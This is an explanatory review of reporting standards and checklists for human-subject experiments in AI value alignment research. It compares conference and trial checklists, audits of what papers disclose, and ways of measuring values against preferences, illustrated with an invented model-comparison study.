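# Reporting standards for human-subject experiments in value alignment research

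## Human-subject studies in value alignment and what reporting standards are for

Value alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour accords with what people consider important. The term has no settled definition. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues found in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) that many papers define it shallowly or not at all. But under almost any definition, researchers have to collect data from people at some point to find out whether a system is aligned. A human-subject experiment collects such data under planned conditions to draw a general conclusion. Its participants may be volunteers who answer a survey about their values, users who talk to a chatbot for several weeks, or annotators, whom companies and laboratories pay to label, rate or compare AI outputs. A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a paper about the experiment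 must disclose.

Researchers disagree about whether annotators count as participants. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics distinguishes annotators from human subjects in its checklist for authors, while other writers regard annotation as a form of participation that carries ethical duties. McKee leans towards counting annotators, mainly because they would then gain protection and oversight. A simpler reason to count them, for reporting purposes, is that when a paper's conclusion rests on annotators' choices, readers need to know who the annotators were and what instructions they had.

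Only a minority of AI papers include original data from human participants. McKee found such data in 534 of 4,551 papers (12%) at the AAAI conference from 2021 to 2023, and in 304 of 5,005 (6%) at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes human studies as still rare in AI safety and ethics, despite a recent rise in experiments on how chatbots affect their users. The 93 researchers who answered the paper's survey broadly agreed that such studies are valuable, and the main obstacles they named were time, money and access to participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one multidisciplinary conference, so the agreement may be weaker in the field as a whole.

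### Five kinds of study

The studies differ in what the researchers want from the people in them.

- Some elicit people's values directly, as the Moral Machine experiment did when it asked visitors to a website whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.
- Others collect preferences in order to train a model: Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank a language model's answers, then trained the model to produce answers of the sort that ranked highly.
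- In a third group people judge a finished model's outputs, as when Geng and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to compare answers from their chatbot Koala with answers from other chatbots.
- Researchers also test whether people can supervise AI when they have help, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a prototype in which a judge who cannot see a photograph decides between two debaters, one honest and one lying, who argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog.
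- Finally, some experiments measure what AI does to its users, among them the large one on emotional reliance by Fang and colleagues (2025).

An annotator's choice of the better of two answers can serve more than one of these purposes. A company can use such choices to train a model without claiming anything about people in general, and Bo and colleagues observe that this work treats the human as a training signal rather than as the subject of research. If the choices are used in an evaluation, the paper usually ends with a general claim about which model people prefer, and that claim needs support. The distinction is not sharp, though, because annotators' preferences shape the trained model's answers for everyone who uses it.

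The demand for such careful experiments is often associated with Irving and Askell's essay. They argued that if developers train AI on people's answers to questions about what they want, human bias and limited knowledge become part of the engineering problem, and only experiments can show how large a part. They thought running those experiments required more than a background in machine learning, so they called for social scientists to help. The essay is not quite the origin of this demand, since Irving and Askell disclaimed novelty and cited earlier projects that combined AI safety with social science. Their request for well-designed experiments also differs from a request for reporting standards.

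Part of their argument does bear on reporting, because they expected people's biases to affect answers differently depending on how a question was asked. For example, "do you prefer A or B?" might draw a worse answer than "do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" If the answer depends on the wording, a paper that omits the wording has left out part of its result.

### Reporting a study and designing one

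Good reporting tells readers what the researchers did and found, completely enough that they can judge the study for themselves. It is separate from good design, which means choosing the participants, the comparison and the measure so that the data can answer the question. A researcher could fully report a poorly designed survey of twelve friends, or describe an excellent experiment in only three vague lines in the appendix of a model's launch paper.

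CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised controlled trials in medicine (experiments that assign participants to conditions by chance), contains no recommendations for designing, conducting or analysing a trial. In *CONSORT 2025 Statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn against using it to score a trial's quality. They do expect it to improve trials indirectly, because researchers who know they must report how they handled missing data are more likely to think about the problem while they can still act on it.

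A full report is useful even when the study is weak. Irving and Askell tried the cat-or-dog debate game informally, and the honest debater won most of the time. This is poor evidence, because they don't say how many games were played or describe the judges. But they also reported that a judge could easily spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, which is easy for someone describing a real photograph and hard for someone inventing one. Honesty would then win for a reason that might not apply to AI debaters, who may be able to lie fluently at speed. Because this was reported, researchers designing a more rigorous version know to prevent judges from using the tactic.

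Irving and Askell's second attempt went worse, but their account of it is probably more useful. Two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because he or she couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. In a later debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. If they had written only that "a pilot gave mixed results", the next group to try expert debates could easily have made the same error and blamed the debaters, or human judgement in general.

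An honest report of a weak study lets readers discount the finding by roughly the right amount and gives the next laboratory something to fix. Hopewell and colleagues note that transparent reports reveal deficiencies where they exist, which lets the field better estimate how common and severe they are. But a report can't repair the study. If the researchers never recorded which version of a model their participants saw, saying so helps readers to be cautious but doesn't recover the missing information.

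### Where the norms come from

Medicine developed reporting standards for experiments earlier. Efforts to improve the reporting of trials increased in the early 1990s, and proposals from the SORT and Asilomar initiatives in 1994 led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. It was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Hopewell and colleagues open the latest revision by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman, who said that readers should not have to "infer what was probably done". They put candidate changes to an international survey, which 317 people answered in its first round, and then to a meeting of 30 invited experts. The revised statement has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial.

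There is decent evidence linking CONSORT to more complete reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items than journals that did not. They do not claim that endorsement caused the difference, which is reasonable because a journal that endorses a standard may also have stricter editors. They also raise the possibility that authors have learned to satisfy more items without telling readers much more of substance. A reporting standard for alignment research could fail in the same way.

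Psychology's standards came about a decade later. The American Psychological Association appointed a working group in 2006, published its report in 2008 and included the standards in the 2010 edition of its *Publication Manual*, the style guide that much of social science follows. Appelbaum, Cooper and colleagues (2018) revised and extended them in *Journal Article Reporting Standards for Quantitative Research in Psychology*. They expect the burden to be small because researchers already have, or should have, the required information from running the study. Their core table applies to any study that collects new data, whatever its design, so the psychology standards fit surveys and rating tasks more naturally than CONSORT, which concentrates on trials that split people into two parallel groups. Many alignment studies show every participant both models.

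Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, came to reporting standards through concerns about statistics. *Moving Transparent Statistics Forward at CHI* (Kay, Haroz and colleagues, 2017) describes an overwhelming response to a discussion group at the field's 2016 CHI conference, which produced rough drafts of guidelines for reviewers. The paper defines "transparent statistics" as statistical reporting whose purpose is to advance science rather than to persuade. *Are You Open?* (Ballou, Warriar and Deterding, 2021) later analysed the transparency and openness guidelines that the field's journals give authors, and discussed whether guidelines based on the natural sciences suit the field. CHI papers improved overall between 2017 and 2022 but still had much room to improve, according to *Good Research Practices (GRP)* (UNIL, 2023), a University of Lausanne project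 page.

### An invented study and the four validities

The following invented study is the running example from here on. A laboratory recruits 240 participants to compare two language models, A and B. Each participant gets 10 prompts from a pool of 40 and, for each prompt, chooses between a response from A and one from B. Of the 2,400 choices, an average of 60 per prompt, 1,344 (56%) go to B. The authors conclude that B is "more aligned with human values".

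The invented study's design is ordinary and has no obvious flaws, but its conclusion may still not follow. Researchers usually assess this using four types of validity from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies them to experiments that measure how access to AI affects people, and they apply fairly easily to the invented study too.

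A construct is something a study aims to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. The score here is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's output, and it is a very indirect measure of the construct, alignment with human values. Participants may have chosen B's responses because they were longer, more fluent or more flattering to the reader. An interviewee of Bo and colleagues complained of an "obsession with a single metric" in the field, and a win rate is such a metric.

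Internal validity is how far researchers can attribute a difference between conditions to the treatment, which in this case is the model that wrote the response. If B's response always appeared on the left, and some participants clicked left whenever they were bored, part of the 56% would be due to the screen layout. Internal validity would also suffer if the company behind B updated it halfway through the study, because "B" would then refer to two systems. If B writes longer responses and participants like length, B still caused the extra choices, so internal validity is intact. However, the step from "chosen more often" to "more aligned" fails, which is a problem of construct validity.

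A claim about "human values" covers everyone, but the data come from 240 people and 40 prompts. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines* advises authors to state which population, task, context and AI implementation they mean their findings to cover, and to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. Under that advice, the invented authors could still publish their 56% figure, but with a much narrower claim.

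The remaining kind, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim and whether the authors interpret it properly. A share of 56% is close to an even split, and the 2,400 choices are not all independent, because each person made ten and each prompt drew about sixty.

A study can be strong on one of the four validities and weak on another. A million participants, for example, would reduce statistical uncertainty but would not improve construct validity. Readers cannot assess any of the four from the account above, because it omits the question on the screen, the order of the responses, the model versions and almost everything about the participants. *Principles and Guidelines* adds transparency as a fifth principle alongside the validities. The invented study shows why this is needed, since the laboratory may have handled all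 of these matters impeccably but nobody outside it could tell.

### What two results need before anyone can compare them

Suppose a second hypothetical laboratory also tests A and B. Its participants rate responses from both models on a scale from 1 to 7 for how well each response respects their values, and B scores 0.4 points higher on average. This gives the first laboratory's finding some support. To say more, a reader needs the studies to measure the same construct, the relation between their samples to be known, and their effects to be on a common scale.

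Studies may use the same word for different constructs. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of "uplift", which one RAND paper uses for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute uses for help that AI might give to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used for changes in performance from one model version to the next. An average of three such "uplift" results would be meaningless. In the invented pair, one laboratory recorded which response people chose and the other asked about respect for their values. Someone might well choose one response because it is useful but rate the other as more respectful.

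The samples need not match. A planned contrast between nurses in Kenya and nurses in Canada, for example, is informative because readers know what differs. But if one paper describes its sample only as "240 participants" and another only as "300 crowdworkers", readers can't tell whether a gap between their results comes from nationality, age, experience with chatbots or chance. Prompts are also a sample, and forty requests for medical advice could easily favour a different model than forty requests for jokes.

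A common scale is the easiest of the three to supply after the fact, provided the data exist. If every participant in the second laboratory rated both models' responses to the same prompts, and the laboratory published the individual ratings, anyone could choose a rule for ties, calculate how often B was rated above A, and compare that share with the first laboratory's 56%. If different people rated the two models, the same calculation would measure something different, because it would compare one person's ratings with another's. The published average of 0.4 points is not enough to calculate either share.

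## What existing checklists ask for and what papers report

No single checklist covers everything a reader needs to know about a value alignment experiment. Large AI conferences usually require authors to complete a conference checklist, which covers instructions, pay and ethics review reasonably well but has almost nothing on measurement or planning. The best way to fill the gap is probably to add GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item list for research that uses language models, and a few of the 33 guidelines for randomised trials in AI evaluation, even when the study is not a trial. Most other checklists suit particular kinds of study.

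### The NeurIPS and ACL checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects submissions without review if the authors leave out its checklist. The 2026 version from NeurIPS has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or n/a. Four of them matter most for studies with human participants:

- Question 7 is about whether the paper gives error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for its main claims, and what source of variation they capture.
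- Question 14 covers the full text of the instructions to participants, screenshots where applicable, and pay.
- Question 15 covers risks to participants and approval by an institutional review board, the committee that vets research ethics at a university or company.
- Question 16 requires a description of how the researchers used language models, if the models are an important, original or non-standard part of the method.

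Question 7 is a weak check on this kind of research. NeurIPS's examples of variation include the split between training and test data and a model's initialisation, which belong to computational experiments, but not differences between people or prompts. In the invented comparison of models A and B, researchers could treat the 2,400 choices as if 2,400 different people had made them, report a win rate of 56% with an interval of roughly 54% to 58%, state the assumption, and truthfully answer yes. The interval would probably be too narrow, because each participant made ten of the choices.

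Question 16 doesn't require a version number. The closest thing is a reminder under question 12, on licences, to state the version of any existing asset, such as a dataset, code or a model.

NeurIPS is also inconsistent about pay. Question 14 requires researchers to pay at least the minimum wage in their own country, while the code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook refers to the minimum in the region where the work takes place. These minimums would be very different for a laboratory in California with annotators in Kenya, so its papers should report the hourly rate and where the annotators live, not just that the laboratory complied.

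Language researchers will more often encounter ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which is used for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It was largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist but contains more about people. Item D1 covers instructions, including warnings about risks such as offensive content. D2 covers recruitment and pay, including whether the pay is adequate for where participants live. D3 covers consent, D4 covers ethics review, and D5 covers the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the people who supplied the data. All five items apply to both annotators and research participants, so the ACL's distinction between the two makes no practical difference here.

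Neither conference asks authors whether they preregistered the study, why they chose their sample size, whom they excluded from the analysis, or what construct they meant to measure. The ACL comes close to asking about constructs when it requires authors who analyse bias in a model to consider which definition of bias they are using and whether they stated it explicitly. An equivalent question about the definition of "alignment" would be easy to add and, for alignment papers, more useful than most of the current questions. NeurIPS asks more generally whether a paper's claims match how far its results are likely to generalise, and a strict reviewer could use that question to challenge the phrase "more aligned with human values".

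The invented laboratory could plausibly answer yes to every question about participants on either conference's checklist by printing the instructions, a screenshot and the hourly rate, and reporting its ethics approval. Readers still wouldn't know why it recruited 240 people, whether it had dropped another 60 for failing an attention check, or whether it chose the win rate after three other measures had favoured A.

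Authors may also answer no. Both conferences accept a negative answer with a proper justification and do not generally treat it as grounds for rejection. NeurIPS gives as one example of a justification that error bars would have taken too much computation. ACL Rolling Review does reject papers whose authors systematically give neither a justification nor the section where the information appears. The leniency is sensible, since the checklists also have to serve theorists and researchers in countries that don't require ethics review, and authors who expected a no to get their paper rejected might be tempted to write yes. But a completed checklist is therefore not evidence that the paper contains the information. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the final paper, so readers can see which items were answered no.

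### Checklists for the AI system

GUIDE-LLM, the checklist Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, covers exactly which language model researchers used and how they used it, which the conference checklists treat lightly. It has items on the model's exact version and date of access, its settings, whether it remembered earlier sessions, the exact prompts, and any system-wide instructions. Other items cover human validation of the model's outputs, the code that calls the model, and ties to AI companies. The checklist applies to experiments in which a model talks to participants, but it has no items on who those participants were, how many took part or what they earned.

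The 14 items came out of a Delphi study, a procedure in which experts judge proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals in between. It went as follows:

1. A core team of ten researchers drafted 29 candidate items from earlier studies, how-to papers and existing checklists, and preregistered the procedure in September 2025.
2. They invited 105 experts, themselves included, and 68 completed the first round. Each expert rated every item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include) and could suggest changes.
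3. The team kept items with a positive average. Only one item, on environmental impact, fell below zero. The team then merged overlapping items, which left 22.
4. In the second round, which closed in March 2026, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item. Twelve of them were new, all from outside North America and Europe. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes, and eight items failed.

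The experts agreed most about basic details, with all 80 voting for the exact model version and 79 for the exact prompts. Conversation transcripts got 66.2%, one vote short of the threshold. The item on discussing ethical implications, which had absorbed an earlier item on informing and debriefing participants, got 56.2%. Several experts told Feuerriegel and colleagues informally that they had voted against items they considered valuable because the items were too specific to some studies or ethics boards already covered them. The online version keeps all eight rejected items as optional. For an experiment in which people talk to a chatbot about their values, the transcripts and the debriefing are among the most important things to report, so researchers should treat both as compulsory.

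The vote shows what experienced researchers are willing to ask of one another, but not that the items improve research. Feuerriegel and colleagues are open about the weaknesses of the process. The experts received co-authorship of the paper for taking part, and every item on the final list came from the core team's first draft.

Companies usually publish their own evaluations in model reports, the long documents that accompany a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these reports that currently covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. If experts graded the model's answers, the report should describe the graders, the grading process and how much the graders agreed. If the report compares the model with people, it should describe who they were, how the company recruited them and elicited their performance, and how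 they performed. The items on graders apply almost unchanged to alignment evaluations, since annotators who judge whether a response is respectful are also graders.

Unlike any conference checklist, STREAM also asks companies to state what evidence would have shown their conclusion to be false, and whether they preregistered this. The invented laboratory could have given readers more information than a significance test provides by stating in advance that it would not call B more aligned if B won fewer than 55% of comparisons, or if B's advantage disappeared among responses of similar length.

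A narrower problem arises when a paper compares an AI system with people, for example by claiming that a model predicts moral judgements better than the average person. McCaslin and colleagues note that model reports sometimes describe a score as above the human average without defining the expertise of the humans. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such human baselines need more rigour and transparency, and provide a reporting checklist. A study that only asks people which model they prefer has no human baseline, so it doesn't need the checklist.

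Researchers may also use machine learning to measure, for example by training a classifier to label 10,000 conversations as respectful or disrespectful of the user's values and then drawing conclusions about chatbots from the labels. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is the checklist that fits this case. It has 32 items in eight sections, agreed among 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, social science and health research. The sections cover topics such as data quality, uncertainty in the model's performance, and leakage, in which information about the right answers gets into the model's training data. Another section covers stating design decisions precisely. To show why it is needed, Kapoor and colleagues cite a review which found that none of the quantitative papers from a leading sociology journal in 2018 described in enough detail the quantity they were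 trying to estimate.

### Guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has the most demanding list, with 33 guidelines for trials of access to AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should preregister the protocol and log any departures from it (guideline 4), calculate the sample size they need (9), and report every exclusion with counts and reasons (11). They should also choose one main outcome before the experiment begins (26) and pilot the instruments that measure it (27).

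The paper also contains a sentence template for conclusions. Authors fill in the population and task, the AI access that participants received, the estimated effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period, and then state the scope beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes further than the design allows. The template is also useful for the invented study, although that study is not a trial of AI access. "B is more aligned with human values" becomes a narrower but true statement, something like "240 adults from one recruitment platform chose B's response over A's in 56% of comparisons, on 40 prompts, in one week in March".

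Nobody has tested whether following these guidelines improves research, as the paper acknowledges. They also demand a lot from a small team, and the paper expresses scepticism about adopting only some of them because they depend on one another. For instance, preregistration does little good if researchers don't disclose all the outcomes they measured. That scepticism seems right for a trial that will inform a deployment decision. It seems too strict for a modest rating study, where explaining the sample size and exclusions improves the paper even if other information is missing.

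Researchers running trials should also use CONSORT 2025, since *Principles and Guidelines* tells them to follow CONSORT and include its diagram of participant flow. It also recommends sharing a completed copy of CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for clinical trials of AI systems, or of SPIRIT-AI, its counterpart for trial protocols. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, such as the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, both extensions assume a medical setting and an intervention that stays the same throughout the trial. The second assumption fails if a developer updates a chatbot halfway through a six-week study.

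### Twelve items compared

The table shows which items in five of the checklists cover twelve things that a reader of an alignment experiment would want to know. Numbers and letters are the checklists' own item labels, and a dash means no item covers the matter. The STREAM column follows that standard's summary checklist.

| What the paper should report | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | GUIDE-LLM | STREAM | 33 guidelines for trials |
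|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct definition | — | Only for bias (A1) | — | Capability tested (1.i) | Main outcome and piloting of measures (26, 27) |
| Preregistration | — | — | — | Only for what would falsify the conclusions (6.ii) | Yes (4) |
| Reason for sample size | — | — | — | — | Yes (9) |
| Sampling method | — | Recruitment (D2) | — | Recruitment of human baseline (5.i-a) | Population and eligibility (10, 20) |
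| Demographics | — | Yes (D5) | — | General description of graders and baseline (2.iv-a, 5.i-a) | Yes (33) |
| Exclusions | — | — | Only of model outputs (E.2) | — | Yes (11) |
| Instructions to participants | Yes (14) | Yes (D1) | — | Grading process (2.iv-b) | Yes (22) |
| Pay | Yes (14) | Yes (D2) | — | — | — |
| Ethics review | Yes (15) | Yes (D4) | Optional item on ethical implications | — | Yes (28) |
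| Model version | Reminder (12) | Reminder (B1) | Yes (B.1) | Yes (3.i) | Name of the AI tool (19) |
| Effect size with interval | Interval, error bars or test (7) | Error bars or summary statistics (C3) | — | Performance with uncertainty (4.i, 4.ii) | Yes (2) |
| Data sharing | Yes (5) | Licence and privacy only (B2, B4) | Code for model calls (F.1) | One example item (1.iii) | Yes (22) |

The NeurIPS column is empty for the first six rows, which are mostly about planning and who took part. The guidelines for trials fill those rows but have two surprising gaps. None of the 33 covers what participants earned or reporting the exact model version, although the paper advises researchers to keep the version fixed. The closest are a requirement to name the AI tool in the title and a suggested check on whether changes to the system during the study affected the results.

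For the invented study, a sensible combination would be the conference's own checklist, the GUIDE-LLM items on the model and its prompts, and guidelines 2, 4, 9, 10, 11, 22 and 26. The psychology standards of Appelbaum and colleagues would be a good alternative to the trial guidelines. Researchers whose annotators rate generated text could also use the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for documenting such evaluations, and those who recruit through a crowdsourcing platform could use the checklist of Ramírez and colleagues.

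Of the items in the table, the checklists cover construct definition least well. Even the guidelines for trials focus on choosing an outcome in advance and testing the instrument, and authors could do both for a win rate without explaining how it relates to alignment. The hypothetical laboratory could follow all of these checklists without saying what it means by "human values".

### What papers report

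Two audits show reasonably well what authors disclose. McKee had a language model go through all 9,556 papers from NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference, in blocks of 1,000 characters and judge whether the authors had collected original data from people. The model identified 838 such papers and then checked them for any report of independent ethics review, informed consent and compensation.

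McKee found that NeurIPS papers with participants reported ethics review, consent and compensation more often than AAAI papers did. Of the 304 NeurIPS papers, 163 (54%) reported ethics review, 133 (44%) consent and 102 (34%) compensation. Of the 534 AAAI papers, 53 (10%) reported ethics review, 14 (3%) consent and 104 (19%) compensation. Across both conferences, about a quarter of the papers reported ethics review, about a quarter reported compensation and 18% reported consent.

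These numbers measure what the papers disclosed, so they don't show that 97% of the AAAI studies went ahead without consent. McKee's instructions to the model also counted annotators as participants, and some annotation researchers presumably thought ethics review didn't apply to their work. Spot checks removed a few papers that the model had wrongly included, but they couldn't find papers that the model had wrongly left out.

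The gap between the conferences is harder to interpret. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, and this may have prompted some of the disclosures, but the conferences differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show whether checklists change behaviour. Part of the gap could also be an artefact. If the published NeurIPS papers included their checklist answers in 2021 and 2022, as they do now, the model could have found a statement about ethics review in a section that AAAI papers lacked.

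McKee looked only at ethical practices. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) covered far more of the method, looking at papers where people judged long passages of generated text. They began with 9,172 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2023 to 2025. They narrowed these to 1,891 using keywords and a majority vote among three language models, then sampled 356 from 2024 and 2025. Five people read the sample and found that 284 of the papers belonged in it.

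The readers answered 37 questions about each paper. Twenty were yes-or-no core criteria, such as whether the paper gives the number of annotators, and any information at all counted as a yes. The sample is fairly close to alignment research. It includes 26 papers on safety and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), and 22% of the papers used the same kind of pairwise comparison as the invented study.

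The typical paper met seven of the 20 criteria. Mei and colleagues don't expect all 20 from everyone, because some are irrelevant to some designs, but they think most studies should reach about 15 or 16. Only five papers met more than 13. Nearly all (98%) named the qualities that people judged, 85% gave the number of outputs judged and 77% the number of annotators. After that the rates fall steeply:

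- About half of the papers included the guidelines that annotators followed.
- 46% reported how far annotators agreed with one another.
- 29% reported pay, and 11% reported whether an ethics board had reviewed the study.
- 19% discussed the limitations of their human evaluation.
- 9% reported any statistical metrics.
- None used a power analysis, which calculates the sample needed to detect an effect of a given size.

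The ACL checklist covers instructions, pay and ethics review, so its presence clearly doesn't guarantee that these details reach the paper.

The studies were also small. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three annotators and 170 judged samples. Of all the papers, 65% gave no information on the platform that annotators came from, and 29% gave no demographic information. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13% used their own authors. No more than 9% gave the annotators' country of residence. Leaving this out matters a great deal in a paper about what people value, though it may not matter much in one about whether summaries are fluent.

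Some of the findings are less certain than they look. Only 6% of papers described filtering out bad data, and Mei and colleagues conclude that quality control is rare. But some studies may have filtered data without reporting it. In a test on five papers, the three contributing readers matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of yes-or-no questions, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Mei and colleagues' template paragraph for good reporting gives 73% for what appears to be the same comparison. Individual percentages could therefore be off by several points, though errors of that size can't explain the gap between 98% and 9%.

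Company reports have similar problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Each company included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The sample is small, and the reports are now well over a year old. According to the paper, much of the improvement would be easy because the companies could learn from one another's best practices.

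Poor documentation of human judgements also affects studies with no human participants. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand used language models as judges, and researchers increasingly collect human ratings to check the accuracy of such judges. If a laboratory validates an automated judge of "respect for the user's values" against three annotators it never describes, everyone who later uses that judge relies on those annotators' judgements without knowing who they were.

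The audit's best result was that 98% of papers named the qualities people judged. A paper could meet this criterion by stating that annotators rated "helpfulness", without explaining what counted as helpful. Only about half of the papers gave any reason for choosing those qualities, and a quarter justified them with earlier research.

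## Defining and measuring alignment with human values

Before readers can treat a score as a measure of value alignment, they need to know how the authors define alignment, whose values they mean, and why a higher score should indicate more alignment. Readers also need evidence that the score stays reasonably stable when the same people answer again.

### Values, goals and preferences

Researchers often use the words "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues suggest treating them as three levels. Values, such as honesty or security, apply across situations. Goals are what people pursue in a particular situation because of their values, and preferences are how they rank the available options in light of their values and goals. It is difficult to infer people's values from their goals or preferences. For example, someone who wants to leave a job may care most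 about family, health or money.

An AI response can match some of a person's preferences, goals and values while conflicting with others. Suppose a woman who values honesty asks a chatbot to write a job application letter. She wants to get an interview, and she prefers short letters. The chatbot writes a short, lively letter that exaggerates her experience. This fits her preference and probably serves her goal, but it conflicts with her values. A long, accurate letter might fit her values but not her preference or goal. If she compares the two quickly and picks the short one, a paper that treats the chosen response as the aligned one will count the exaggerated letter as aligned.

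Past choices can mislead in a similar way. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an email assistant that sends a student an email refusing a thesis extension because its accurate record of the user's choices shows that the user has always refused such requests. But this student has had a family emergency, and the user would have put care for the student above consistency.

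McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI agents, which no single score could capture. Hegemann and colleagues measure a narrower concept, how closely a user thinks an agent's values, goals and preferences match their own. Either definition is usable, but readers need to know which one a paper adopts.

### What 94 papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. Most (91%) did not identify any group of people whose values AI should follow, yet 90% treated values as measurable.

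The 82% probably overstates how common the substitution is in alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues selected their sample from 576 papers that cite four influential ones. At least three of those four are about training models on human preferences, so papers that cite them are more likely to use preferences too.

The figure for definitions is uncertain for a different reason, which applies to any study with human judges. Two readers examined each paper, and on whether it defined values they agreed 75.1% of the time. That sounds respectable. But two readers who each answer "no" 79% of the time would agree on 66.8% of papers by luck (0.79² + 0.21²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

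κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.751 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues report an average of 0.22 across pairs of readers. But by a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the sample would still lack a definition even if every disputed paper contained one.

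A short statement of whose preferences a model was aligned to can be enough. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 on annotators' rankings, wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### The case against preferences, and for them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences contain too little information to represent values. A preference only orders two options. It might reflect what someone tends to choose, what they like, or what they judge best overall, but it doesn't include the reasons for the ordering. Those reasons come from values such as honesty and health, which people use to construct their preferences. A model that learns only the orderings therefore has little basis for predicting what the same person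 would endorse in a new situation.

They also argue that people can't always weigh their values on one scale. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good. A forced choice hides this. In the invented comparison of models A and B, participants had to choose one response every time, so the data don't show which choices were firm judgements and which were made without a clear preference.

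Tan and colleagues still accept preference data for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. In these tasks, people usually know how to trade off quality against cost or time against comfort, and a ranking captures the result well enough. If the invented study's 40 prompts were all requests for help with spreadsheets and its conclusion were about usefulness, a win rate would be a sensible measure.

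There is also a practical argument for using preferences, because the alternatives have problems too. McKinlay and colleagues note that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples. The values people do express may also not match their choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, analysed answers from 47 Americans who completed a standard values questionnaire and then worked through more than 100 everyday dilemmas, each with four options that expressed different values. Across the ten values in the questionnaire, the correlation between scores and choices was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation across ten values is imprecise, and the dilemmas were hypothetical, but the result is a reason not to assume that a values questionnaire shows what people would do.

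Aggregate preferences are also reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements had labels and 0.966 when they didn't. However, a reliable estimate can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure.

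Researchers could measure values more directly by having people rank them. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Only eight statements could go in the top column, so participants had to make trade-offs. Language models ranked the same statements, so the researchers could compare whole sets of priorities. They describe the human result as a reference for their instrument and sample, not as universal morality. This method is slower than pairwise comparison and does not test whether a model's everyday responses follow those priorities.

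Most laboratories should probably keep collecting preferences and report them as preferences. Those that want to claim they are measuring human values need the kind of evidence psychologists collect to validate a new questionnaire.

### How Hegemann and colleagues validated a scale

The Perceived Value Alignment Scale is a 13-item questionnaire about how a user sees an AI system, and its development is a good model of how to connect a score to a construct. After defining the construct, Hegemann and colleagues proceeded as follows:

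1. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires on related topics, such as teamwork and shared understanding. They reworded the items to fit any AI system, partly with a language model, and removed those that were redundant or irrelevant. This left 274.
2. Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or scale development read the definition and rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4. The 106 items with an average above 2.5 survived. This step supports content validity, which is how well the items cover the construct.
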